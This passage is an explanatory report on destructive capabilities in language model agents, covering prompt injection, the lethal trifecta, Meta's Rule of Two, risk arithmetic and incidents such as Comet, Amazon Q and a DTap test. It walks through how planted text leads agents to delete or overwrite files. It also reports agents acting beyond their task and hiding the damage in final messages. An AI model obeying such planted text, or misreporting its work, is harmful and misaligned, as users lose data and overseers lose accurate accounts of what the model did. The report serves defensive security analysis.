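# Destructive tools in language model agents: the risks of untrusted and trusted input

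## What an agent can do with tools, and which actions destroy

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it can explain how to delete a file but can't delete it. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools for operations such as reading a document, sending a message or running a program. Other software carries out these operations when the model requests them. The agent works through a task by calling tools repeatedly and reading the results. Zhong, Liao and colleagues note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that coding agents are the dominant kind on people's own computers, and that products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have reached millions of users.

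Many tools only let an agent read information. A *destructive capability* is a tool or permission that lets an agent change or remove something of value, or take an action that is hard to reverse. An agent can misuse such a capability because an outsider planted text in something it reads, or because the model made a mistake while carrying out a legitimate request.

Suppose an office agent works for one employee of a firm. It can read her inbox and a folder she shares with her department, delete files in that folder, and email her colleagues. It cannot open web pages, and the firm's mail server rejects any email the agent addresses to someone outside the firm. People outside can still email her, so their text reaches the agent.

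### The agent loop

Suppose the employee asks the agent to clear last year's budget drafts out of the shared folder and let the team know. The *harness*, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and applies rules to them, first puts together the *context*: all the text the model has before it when it chooses its next step. At the start that is the firm's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's request. The loop that follows is nearly the same in Anthropic's *How tool use works* and in Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent:

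1. The harness sends the context to the model.
2. The model produces either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and its inputs. Here the first call asks for a list of the files in the folder.
3. The harness runs the operation.
4. The harness adds the result, here a list of file names, to the context and goes back to the first step.

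On the next pass, the model may open a file to check its date, then call the delete tool. Later, it may email the team and report back.

The model never touches the folder, because it "never runs anything on its own", in Anthropic's words. The harness runs the tools, so it is the natural place for a check, but a check there is optional. The ready-made loop in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs tools as the model calls them, and developers who want a person to approve calls have to write their own loop. The harness also usually acts with the user's authority. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that run hundreds of file operations and shell commands on a person's machine with that person's privileges. If the employee can delete her department's files, an agent running under her account can too.

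The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but not the code that carries out the call. It therefore has no information about whether "delete" moves a file to a recycle bin or erases it permanently, unless the developer included this in the description or the result.

What the agent reads, by contrast, stays in its context. Bolin explains that each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, unchanged, and that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A message that the office agent opened at its third step is still in the context at its thirtieth, when it calls the delete tool. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version only when the context grows too long.

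### Why instructions and data arrive together

Before the model processes the context, software converts it into *tokens*, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as a word or part of a word. The firm's instructions, the employee's request and the body of a stranger's email become a single sequence of integers.

Developers label the parts of the text a model reads. In harmony, the format that OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models, special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a header gives its role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). According to OpenAI, the model gives the roles priority in that order when instructions conflict. Tool output comes last, including any email the agent fetched through a tool. But training only makes the model tend to follow this order, and it can fail to do so.

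Database software can enforce a separation between commands and data. Websites using SQL, the standard language for querying databases, were long vulnerable to attacks in which a visitor typed a command into a web form and the database executed it. Parameterised queries prevent this by having the developer fix the structure of the query in advance, so that the database engine treats whatever is entered in the blanks as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argued that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The software developer Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described everything as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*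 (2026) likewise states that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but create no hard security boundary.

Whether the mixing makes complete prevention impossible is a harder question. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, an unreviewed preprint by independent researchers, claim a proof. They start from the fact that a model turns every token into a vector through one shared table, so that "delete" gets the same vector whether the employee or a stranger wrote it. Now let a detector judge from such a representation where the text came from, with both origins equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

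½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. For single tokens the overlap is certain, since instructions and data share ordinary words. Deeper in the model each representation also reflects the surrounding text, role markers included, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. Their argument also leaves open how often a real model would err. And they exempt systems in which something outside the model decides which tool calls may run, a point that matters for anyone who designs a harness.

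### Trusted input, untrusted content and prompt injection

*Trusted input* means instructions and data that come only from the user, the operator (here the firm that set the agent up) or sources they control. *Untrusted content* is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written or altered, however honest that person is. A message from a well-meaning colleague is therefore untrusted, and so is a spreadsheet that a colleague saved to the shared folder from a supplier's email.

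*Prompt injection* is text placed in content an agent reads that makes the agent follow the text's author instead of its user. Willison, who coined the term after SQL injection, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a person attacks a model directly to get embarrassing or forbidden output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls prompt injection "indirect" when a third party plants the text, and notes that the victim is often the user. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives an example close to the office agent, in which someone asks for a summary of new mail and text that the mail program never displays gets the agent to delete files.

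David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to act on its behalf. In the worst case, he says, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. For the office agent, this means a stranger could delete from the department's folder and use the employee's internal mail.

Trusted input doesn't guarantee safety either. If an employee asks an agent to delete last year's drafts, the agent can still delete the wrong files, even when its context contains no text from outsiders.

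### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security specialists sort harm by what the victim loses. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide to protecting against destructive events, gives the usual definitions. *Confidentiality* means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, *integrity* means guarding it against improper modification or destruction, and *availability* means timely and reliable access to it.

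*Exfiltration* is the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. It breaches confidentiality but leaves the owner with the data, whereas deletion takes the data away. If the office agent deletes the only copy of the current budget, the department loses both integrity and availability. If last night's backup survives, the file is unavailable until someone restores it, and only today's edits are permanently lost. Overwriting harms integrity first, because the file still opens under its old name but has the wrong contents, and people may work from it for weeks before anyone notices. The old contents are as unavailable as if the agent had deleted them.

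This damage can happen without an attacker. Cawthra and colleagues list "honest mistakes" alongside ransomware and malicious insiders among the causes organisations have to prepare for.

NIST's work on attacks against AI uses the same three headings, but "availability" there means the availability of the AI system itself. Injected text can reduce it by keeping a chatbot busy with a pointless task or stopping it from using search. If a stranger hijacks an agent and makes it erase a folder, the attack fits under NIST's integrity heading.

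Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, and examined the impact of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Writes made up 44 per cent of these cases, including some where agents replaced source files with placeholder text or cut them to zero bytes. Deletions made up 39 per cent and leaks of secrets 17 per cent, so more than four in five cases harmed integrity or availability. The sample underrepresents leaks, because most of the reports are GitHub issues and nobody files an issue about a leak they haven't noticed. The percentages also don't give a rate of accidents per task, since nobody counted the tasks that went well.

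### Deleting files, sending email and running shell commands

| Capability | What it can damage | Can someone undo it? | Is it a way to communicate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting files | Availability, and integrity where no good copy survives | Yes, with a backup, recycle bin or version history; otherwise often not | No |
| Sending email | Confidentiality, and whatever recipients change because of the message | Not once someone has read it or acted on it | Yes |
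| Running shell commands | Anything within reach of the account that runs them | Depends on the command | Yes, wherever the network allows it |

The harm a deletion does varies between machines, depending on whether the data can be recovered. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the victim could recover, 31 per cent were easy to repair, for example from version control, and 29 per cent took substantial effort, such as a restore from backups. The remaining 40 per cent were beyond recovery, with 23 per cent total losses and 17 per cent partial ones, typically work that nobody had yet saved to version control. These figures include leaks, which no backup can repair. An attacker can use a delete tool to destroy the budget but not to read it, because the tool sends no information to anyone outside.

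Email destroys little directly, but it can cause harm through the people and programs that receive it. NIST gives the example of a mail assistant that forwards selected messages to an attacker's inbox, and another of a malicious email that makes the assistant send similar emails to every contact, spreading the attack like a worm. The firm's mail server blocks the forwarding, but the worm could still spread inside the firm if colleagues use agents of their own. The office agent could also breach confidentiality within the firm by pasting salary figures into a message to the whole department, or tell the team in the employee's name that a wrong version of the budget is final. Even where a mail system can withdraw an unread message, it can't reverse a disclosure once someone has read it. As the UT Austin slides put it, "Disclosure has no undo". The agent can't send email outside the firm, so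 it lacks the external communication that, combined with private data and untrusted content in one agent, makes up what Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

A shell is a program that runs other programs on command. Docker's *Shell Tool* is among the most powerful tools an agent can have, and its listed uses include building software, installing packages and querying online services. Unlike a delete tool, which does one thing, a shell lets the agent run any program its account is allowed to run, and write or install more. It can delete, overwrite or encrypt files, and it can send email if the machine has a mail program and a connection. A shell therefore includes most other tools, which is why some researchers now favour agents that have only a shell. The effects of commands can also build up, because in Anthropic's *Bash tool* the application keeps a single session alive, so each command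 can use the files and settings left by earlier ones.

Restrictions on an agent's other tools are much less effective when it also has a shell. A harness can block its own file tool from writing to a protected folder, but that rule does not cover the separate programs that a shell command starts. Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 of their 290 reports. Developers respond by filtering the text of commands, but these filters also have limits.

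Whether a shell command can be undone depends on the command. The UT Austin slides rank actions by how reversible they are. With version control, a user can see and reverse an edit to a project file. Once an agent pushes code to a shared repository, the code has left the machine and other people start to build on it. Installing a package runs a stranger's code with the user's privileges, and an upload cannot be undone.

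The office agent has no shell. If the firm gave it one, say to convert documents, that one tool would let the agent do anything the shell's account has permission to do. To keep the agent from making outside contact, the firm would also have to block the shell's network access.

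## Which combinations of capabilities lead to harm

Two rules of thumb give different results for the office agent because they cover different kinds of harm. The agent can't communicate with anyone outside the firm, so it lacks one of the three capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta. But it has all three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two, so under that rule it should not run unsupervised.

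### The lethal trifecta

Willison proposed the lethal trifecta in June 2025 to explain how an attacker can steal data through an agent. The theft requires three capabilities in the same agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, including images
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

An attacker steals data by planting text that instructs the agent, using the agent's access to obtain the data, and receiving it through a channel the agent can use to send data out. The theft fails if the attacker lacks the planted text, the access or the channel.

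Ways for an agent to send data out are easy to overlook. Willison includes any request to an online service, loading an image, and even a link that the user clicks, since a web address can contain stolen data. A single tool can supply all three capabilities. A connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, let agents read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that could expose the private data.

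The outward channel is usually the easiest capability to remove, because an agent without private data or outside content is much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because its limits are deterministic and don't rely on another model that an attacker could also subvert. But OpenAI warns that planted text can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and affect its behaviour.

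That warning matters more when the agent has a destructive tool. In one of Willison's examples from June 2025, a hostile email asks an assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox. Closing the outward channel would stop the forwarding, but the agent could still delete the messages. That November, Willison (2025) acknowledged in *Prompt injection*, a series on his weblog, that the trifecta covers only data exfiltration and that agents with tools face other risks, some of them "even nastier".

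An attacker can also use an agent to steal money without stealing any data. *Beyond the lethal trifecta*, a post by Blue41, which sells monitoring for agents, describes an insurer's agent that reads claims and can approve payouts. A claimant hides text in a claim document, and the agent pays the amount the text specifies into the claimant's account.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers actions as well as leaks. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

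- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **[B]** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three in one session, meaning within a single context window, should not operate autonomously. It needs supervision, through either human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta adapted the name and form of its rule from a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser. Willison (2025) noted that Chromium's developers may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version is broader than the trifecta because [B] covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and [C] covers changing state as well as external communication.

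That leaves three permitted pairs, and Meta gives an example of each:

| Permitted pair | Meta's example | How Meta restricts the remaining property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [A] and [B] | A travel assistant that searches the web and uses the customer's private information | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned |
| [A] and [C] | A web research assistant that fills out forms and sends requests to arbitrary sites | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions, and the agent gets little private information beyond the request |
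| [B] and [C] | An internal coder that runs code and changes production systems | A filter checks who wrote the data that the agent reads, and people review what it wrongly blocks |

The safety of each design depends on how well its restriction works. In the commentary *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the practitioner mbgsec doubts that the internal coder's filter would work, because most code contributions carry no signature to prove who wrote them. mbgsec also asks how a mail agent can tell spam, which is untrusted, from private mail, which is sensitive, when both arrive in one inbox. For a mail agent with [B] and [C], Meta suggests processing only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This makes an attack less likely, but a friend can forward a stranger's text without reading it closely.

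Meta also allows an agent to change pairs during a session. For example, it could browse the internet with [A] and [C], then make a one-way switch to internal systems once the harness has disabled communication. This prevents data theft, but the web pages are still in the agent's context, so text planted in them could make it delete internal files unless the harness also removes the agent's ability to change state. Meta's definition of [C] covers this ability, although the example mentions only communication.

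Starting a new session doesn't always remove untrusted content either. One agent may read a stranger's text and write a file, which another agent may later treat as internal data. In a Hacker News discussion of the rule, reproduced on the site frontpage, a commenter argued that anything an agent writes after reading untrustworthy input should count as untrustworthy too. When another commenter asked about a firm's customer database, Willison similarly replied that the database is untrusted if an attacker can add entries through a web form.

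### The dispute over "safe"

Meta's diagram originally marked each two-way overlap as "safe". Willison praised the rule on his weblog but soon added an objection to the post. He wrote that an agent that combines untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state can cause harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He also saw that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. The newsletter edition of the post, Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), contains the praise but not the objection.

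Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta who co-wrote the rule, replied in the Hacker News thread. He called the concern about the label "100% valid" and described the rule as a minimum bar, and Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk". But he defended the pair, arguing that property [B] covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can write and communicate freely but not with "any systems that matter" for its user's security. His example was an agent in a tight sandbox. Meta makes the same assumption in its post when it concludes that an injection against such an agent would have no meaningful impact.

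Much of the dispute depends on how broadly one reads [B]. Suppose an agent maintains a town's public events page, where it reads visitors' suggestions and can edit or delete entries. It has no private data. If [B] means private data, the agent has only two of the properties and the rule permits it, although a visitor could plant text that makes the agent wipe the page. If [B] includes any system whose loss would matter, the page is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

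On this broader reading, a destructive capability always combines [B] and [C], because an agent that can delete something of value has access to a sensitive system and can change its state. Under the rule, such an agent should therefore not read untrusted content unsupervised. A commenter in the thread came close to this conclusion, writing that the choice seemed to be between untrustworthy inputs and sensitive systems.

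The web research assistant is a harder case. It has none of the user's logged-in sessions, so it can destroy little that belongs to the user, but it submits forms to other people's sites. Planted text could make it fill a clinic's appointment system with false bookings, or cancel a stranger's reservation on a site that asks only for a booking number. Either attack would harm the clinic or the stranger while the user lost nothing. Ayzenberg's definition leaves these systems outside [B] because he judges what matters by the user's security.

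Willison is therefore right that the pair can produce harm, and Ayzenberg is right that the rule limits the harm done to the user. They are considering harm to different people. Meta's list of threats that the rule does not cover includes the "proliferation of spam", which harms third parties.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew much the same boundary in *SPIDES*, a security system for browser agents. They assume the user has accounts only on a list of trusted sites. On those sites, SPIDES treats clicks, page visits and form submissions as consequential and asks the user to approve any that untrusted data influenced. On all other sites, it checks only whether the agent would send data to someone not authorised to see it. A false booking with invented details would pass this check if the clinic were not on the user's list.

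This boundary is practical. A single browser tool can follow a link with one click and delete an account with the next, and the harness can't distinguish the two in advance. If SPIDES treated every click as consequential, the user would get many approval requests.

Meta keeps untrustworthy data away from the internal coder, but gives it access to production systems and wants to minimise human intervention so that it can work at scale. Even with a perfect filter, the coder could delete a production database by mistake. Meta lists "agent mistakes" and "excessive privileges" among the threats that the rule doesn't address, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. A developer who reads only the diagram could easily miss these limits.

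### Conditions for theft, sabotage and accident

It is clearer to state separate conditions for each kind of harm. Let U stand for untrusted content in the agent's context, P for access to private data, O for an outward channel to the attacker, and D for a destructive capability. Then:

- **Theft** through planted text requires U and P and O.
- **Sabotage**, meaning damage that an outsider causes through planted text, requires U and D.
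- **Accident**, meaning damage that the model causes by its own error, requires only D.

These conditions are necessary for harm but not sufficient. An agent that meets the condition for sabotage may still ignore the planted text, and one that meets the condition for an accident may complete its task correctly.

Andrew Bullen, who heads AI security at the payments company Stripe, named the condition for sabotage in a March 2026 talk. According to ai-era's notes on the talk, *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (2026), he called the combination of untrusted content and a sensitive action the "lethal bifecta". For Bullen, sensitive actions are mainly writing to production systems, broad communications and sending messages. ai-era's *Lethal Bifecta* explains why Stripe needs a separate safeguard for each kind of attack. Controls on outbound traffic don't catch a destructive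 write to the company's own database, and a review of sensitive actions doesn't catch a quiet upload to an attacker's site.

In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) proves a version of this separation. Dongol compares a real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and reads untrusted content as data, but never obeys instructions in it. The real agent has *relative integrity* if an attacker can't make it do anything they couldn't make the reference agent do. It has *relative security*, the matching property for confidentiality, if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't.

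Neither property implies the other. One of Dongol's examples is an assistant that answers every email with the user's calendar. If an attacker makes it reply twice, the second reply reveals nothing new, but the assistant has taken an action that nobody requested. In the EchoLeak attack, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put a user's data into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally includes images in its answers, so it did nothing unusual, but the data leaked.

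In a third example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the invoice contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. If the agent obeys, it lacks relative integrity, because the reference never deletes anything for this task. If the instruction is instead to change the payee, the agent can obey and still have relative integrity, because an attacker could have written the same payee in the ordinary field and the reference would have paid. The weakness in that case is in the task, which lets whoever writes the invoice choose who gets the money.

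Dongol's definition also separates sabotage from accident. An agent that always pays a second person, regardless of what the invoice contains, has a bug, but it still has relative integrity because no attacker influences the payment. A proof of relative integrity therefore gives no protection against errors the agent would make anyway. In a post from August 2026, Willison similarly lists accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files or clearing a production database, separately from prompt injection, which worries him more.

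The conditions show what a developer gains by removing each capability:

| Capability removed | Theft | Sabotage | Accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outward channel | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Private data | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Untrusted content | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Destructive capability | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |

A tool can supply more than one capability. External email, for example, is both an outward channel and a destructive capability.

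For the office agent, U, P and D hold, but O fails, at least for outsiders. So an outsider can't use the agent to steal data but can use it for sabotage. The agent can also cause an accident.

Meta describes a mail agent that resembles the office agent. It reads mail from anyone but can send new messages only to trusted recipients, and Meta counts it as having only [A] and [B]. The office agent has similar limits on its mail, but its delete tool changes state, so it also has [C].

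Even the claim that O fails needs checking. A colleague who plants text in the shared folder can receive internal mail, so for that person the mail system is an outward channel. Images can also get data past the restriction on external mail. In May 2026 Willison reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened one of these messages, the mail program could load an external image and leak data through the request. The office firm's mail server wouldn't stop this, because no email leaves the firm, so the firm would also have to prevent its mail programs from loading external images.

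The firm could instead remove the untrusted content. It would have to block the agent's access to the inbox and limit the agent to files that only the employee or the firm could have written. This would rule out sabotage but not accidents.

### Expected loss per run

The conditions show which harms are possible but not how much they matter. A simple formula gives the average damage from sabotage and accident each time the agent runs:

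expected loss per run = (q·a + e)·L

Here q is the chance that the agent meets planted text during a run, a is the chance that it obeys the text and does damage, e is the chance that it does damage through its own error, and L is the average loss that remains after recovery. The formula leaves out harm from stolen data, which would need a separate term. It also uses the same L for sabotage and accident, although an attacker may pick a more valuable target than a random error would hit. Adding q·a and e counts a run with both kinds of failure twice, which overstates the chance of damage, but the difference is negligible when the rates are small.

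Suppose the office agent reads planted text in 2 per cent of its runs and follows it in 5 per cent of those runs, so q·a is 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that its own errors cause damage in 0.1 per cent of runs, and that the average loss after recovery is £2,000. The expected loss is (0.001 + 0.001) × £2,000, or £4 per run. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Measured rates of attack and error vary widely between models and tests.

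If the firm removes an outward channel that the agent doesn't need for its destructive actions, none of the four quantities has to change. The expected loss from damage stays at £4, and the firm saves only the cost of stolen data. If the firm instead keeps all planted text away from the agent, q is zero and the formula becomes e·L, which is £2 per run. A model that never obeyed planted text would give the same result, because a would be zero. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection therefore leaves half the loss in this example. Better backups that reduced L to £200 would cut the total from £4 to 40 pence, because L multiplies both terms.

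The formula also shows why the number of properties is an incomplete guide to risk. If Meta's internal coder has a perfect filter, the same error rate of 0.1 per cent, and an average loss of £500,000 when it damages a production system, its expected loss is £500 per run, 125 times that of the office agent. Yet the Rule of Two requires supervision for the office agent but not for the coder.

### How small rates accumulate

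A failure rate of 0.1 per cent sounds low, but people use agents repeatedly. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per run, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent after 100 runs and about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) after 1,000. A firm in which fifty employees each use the agent twenty times a day would reach 1,000 runs in one day. At the office agent's combined rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance after 1,000 runs is 86 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent, the firm would need a failure rate of about 1 in 19,500 runs.

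Bullen told his audience that even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure under attack was too high. Tests of a few hundred attempts can't establish rates that low. Willison reports that a test commissioned by Anthropic in July 2026 recorded no successes in 720 injection attempts against its newest models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

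The assumption that failures are independent is rough even for accidents. An agent that misreads a folder name one night may misread it again the next, so its failures may cluster. The assumption is even less accurate for a persistent attacker, who can learn from failed attempts and reuse whatever works.

Suppose an attacker has 100 different texts, of which one always works and the others never do. A text chosen at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If each attempt were an independent draw at that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63 per cent. But an attacker who tries each text once is certain to find the one that works, and can then reuse it until someone fixes the weakness. This is why Willison, in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, calls 99 per cent "a failing grade" in application security.

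The attacker needs to see which attempts succeed. A commenter in the thread that frontpage reproduces argued that this is hard when a person runs an agent once on a changing task, because the attacker has to plant the text in advance and may never see the result. A system that does the same job repeatedly, such as an automated order-taker at a drive-through, gives the attacker many chances to watch and adjust.

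The attacker can also increase q by sending the office agent fifty emails instead of one, and increase L by choosing a file that has no backup.

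## How planted text leads an agent to destroy

Suppose a stranger wants to delete the current budget of the office agent's department. The stranger has no account at the firm, so they can't open the shared folder where the budget is kept. But the agent reads the employee's inbox and can delete files in that folder, so a single email with instructions to delete the budget may be enough.

### From planted text to a lost file

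The attack would take six steps:

1. The stranger sends the employee an email that contains an instruction to delete the budget.
2. The employee asks the agent to summarise her new mail, and the harness adds the email to the context.
3. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and calls the tool that lists the shared folder.
4. The harness returns the file names, and the model calls the delete tool on the budget.
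5. The harness deletes the file, because the employee's account has permission to do so.
6. The model writes the summary and leaves out the deletion.

The stranger doesn't need to know the file's name or location, because the agent can look them up. The attack can still fail, because the model may not follow the instruction, the harness may require the employee to approve the deletion, or a backup may make the loss temporary.

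Sabotage doesn't require a way to send information out of the firm's systems, because the damage is done as soon as the harness runs the delete call. But unless the damage is visible from outside, as when a public web page disappears, the attacker may never learn whether the attack worked and can't tell which wording failed.

The employee may not notice promptly either. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to see only an agent's final message, and that the log of its tool calls is often too long and complex to check. In one of their test scenarios, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user would miss the deadline even though the assistant deletes nothing.

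Some agents refuse a harmful request only after acting on it, which is too late to save a deleted file. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents built with two developer toolkits, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK. These agents frequently carried out a harmful tool call before refusing. Chen and colleagues suspect that the toolkits favour sending several calls in a batch, which leaves the model little chance to consider the consequences of each one.

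### The confused deputy

The office agent uses the employee's authority to delete the budget for someone who has no such authority. This makes it a *confused deputy*, a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) that David C applied to language models.

Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory contained the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output to it. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

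The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the permission that Tymshare had added. It had no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Hardy notes that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the permission.

If an agent can only summarise mail, planted text can make it produce a bad summary. If the firm later adds a delete tool, the same weakness can let planted text make the agent delete the department's files, even though nobody has changed the model or how it reads mail.

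Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to add each new one to the compiler's list. It could refuse to write to the directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to put output there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, and soon found that some programs needed more than two.

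Hardy's solution is the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises whoever holds it to use that file. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing records would not have a capability for those records, and so could not give one to the compiler.

This repair is harder to apply to a language model. Hardy's compiler received the customer's file name as a separate input, so a programmer could trace where it came from. The office agent's model reads the employee's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, so when it requests that the budget be deleted, the harness can't tell which of the two people wanted that. Developers therefore have to separate the two sources outside the model, using designs that keep planted text away from tools.

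### Perplexity's Comet and a Google Drive

In December 2025 a security researcher demonstrated a destructive email attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity (Rousseau, 2025, *From Inbox to Wipeout*). The user had connected Comet to Gmail and Google Drive, so the agent could read email and move, rename or delete files.

The attacker's email looked like a friendly note from a colleague about tidying the Drive. It contained a request to delete certain types of file and any files that were not in a folder. The user then asked the agent to check her email and complete her recent organisation tasks. The agent found the note and moved the files to the trash without asking her to confirm.

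Rousseau works for Straiker, which sells security products for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in such findings. The post includes a picture of the deleted files in the trash but gives no success rate for the attack. Rousseau attributes the agent's compliance partly to the email's polite tone and orderly steps, but reports no comparison with emails written differently.

The damage was also less severe than the word "wipeout" suggests. The email in the demonstration asked the agent to delete only some of the files, although The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that the attack wipes a user's entire Drive. Google Drive keeps deleted files in the trash for a time, so an owner who notices soon enough can restore them. An agent that emptied the trash would prevent this, and Rousseau recommends that agents ask for confirmation before emptying it.

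Neither Rousseau nor The Hacker News reports a response from Perplexity to this attack. The Hacker News mentions a patch for Comet, but it addressed HashJack, a separate attack in which Cato Networks hid instructions in web addresses.

The two accounts also disagree about whether this was a prompt injection. Rousseau calls it one, while The Hacker News writes that the attack relied on neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection. The user had told the agent to carry out tasks it found in her inbox, so in a sense the agent did what she asked. The weakness resembles the one in Dongol's invoice example, where the task lets whoever writes the invoice choose the payee. Here, the user's request let anyone who could email her give the agent a task. A filter that looks for text contradicting the user's request might not flag the email, even though she didn't want to lose the files.

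### Amazon Q's own release

Planted text can also reach an agent through its vendor. In July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of an extension that adds its coding assistant, Amazon Q, to the Visual Studio Code editor. The release contained an instruction for the agent to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources.

*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains how malicious code got into version 1.84.0 of the extension. The extension's automated build system held an access token with broader permissions than it should have had. An attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the release process included it automatically. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS concluded that it had not changed any customer's systems. AWS revoked the token,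 withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0 without the code. It also told customers to remove 1.84.0, because the code remained in existing installations.

404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker claimed to have got in by submitting a pull request and to have wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater". 404 Media judged the risk that computers would actually be wiped to be low, although the hacker claimed to have had enough access to do far more damage.

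Because the code never ran, the incident provides no evidence about whether the model would have obeyed the instruction. It does show that avoiding suspicious emails and web pages isn't enough. A developer who let the agent read only her own files would still have received the instruction, because it came with the product. Customers don't control a vendor's release, so it isn't strictly trusted input, but they have to treat it as trusted to use the product.

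### A documentation task in DTap

Chen and colleagues published a test in May 2026 in which planted text caused destruction, though only in a simulation. Their platform, DTap, imitates more than 50 services and computer environments so that researchers can attack agents without harming anyone.

In this test, a user asks the agent to collect the documentation comments from a project's Python files into one document. The attacker wants the agent to overwrite the project's core source file during this task. The planted text is in the description of the file-writing tool, where it looks like a rule about how to use the tool. The agent therefore has the text in its context before it opens any files. An attacker could plant the text by compromising the tool's supplier.

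Chen and colleagues show GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Agents SDK, searching for the Python files, reading all five, creating a folder and writing the document correctly. The model then replaced the core file, which had contained 30 lines of working code, with a single placeholder line. In its final message, it reported only that the documentation was finished.

The attack worked on five of the eight combinations of model and *framework*, the software that supplies the harness. The five included ones with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The attack failed against Claude Opus 4.6 in both frameworks tested, and against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that was less reliable at ordinary file tasks. This result doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general, because Chen and colleagues chose this one from 200 attacks on file systems as an illustration.

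The user would receive the document she asked for. She might not discover the damage until she next ran the project or looked at the core file. If somebody had committed the latest version to version control, she could restore the file easily.

### Delayed effects

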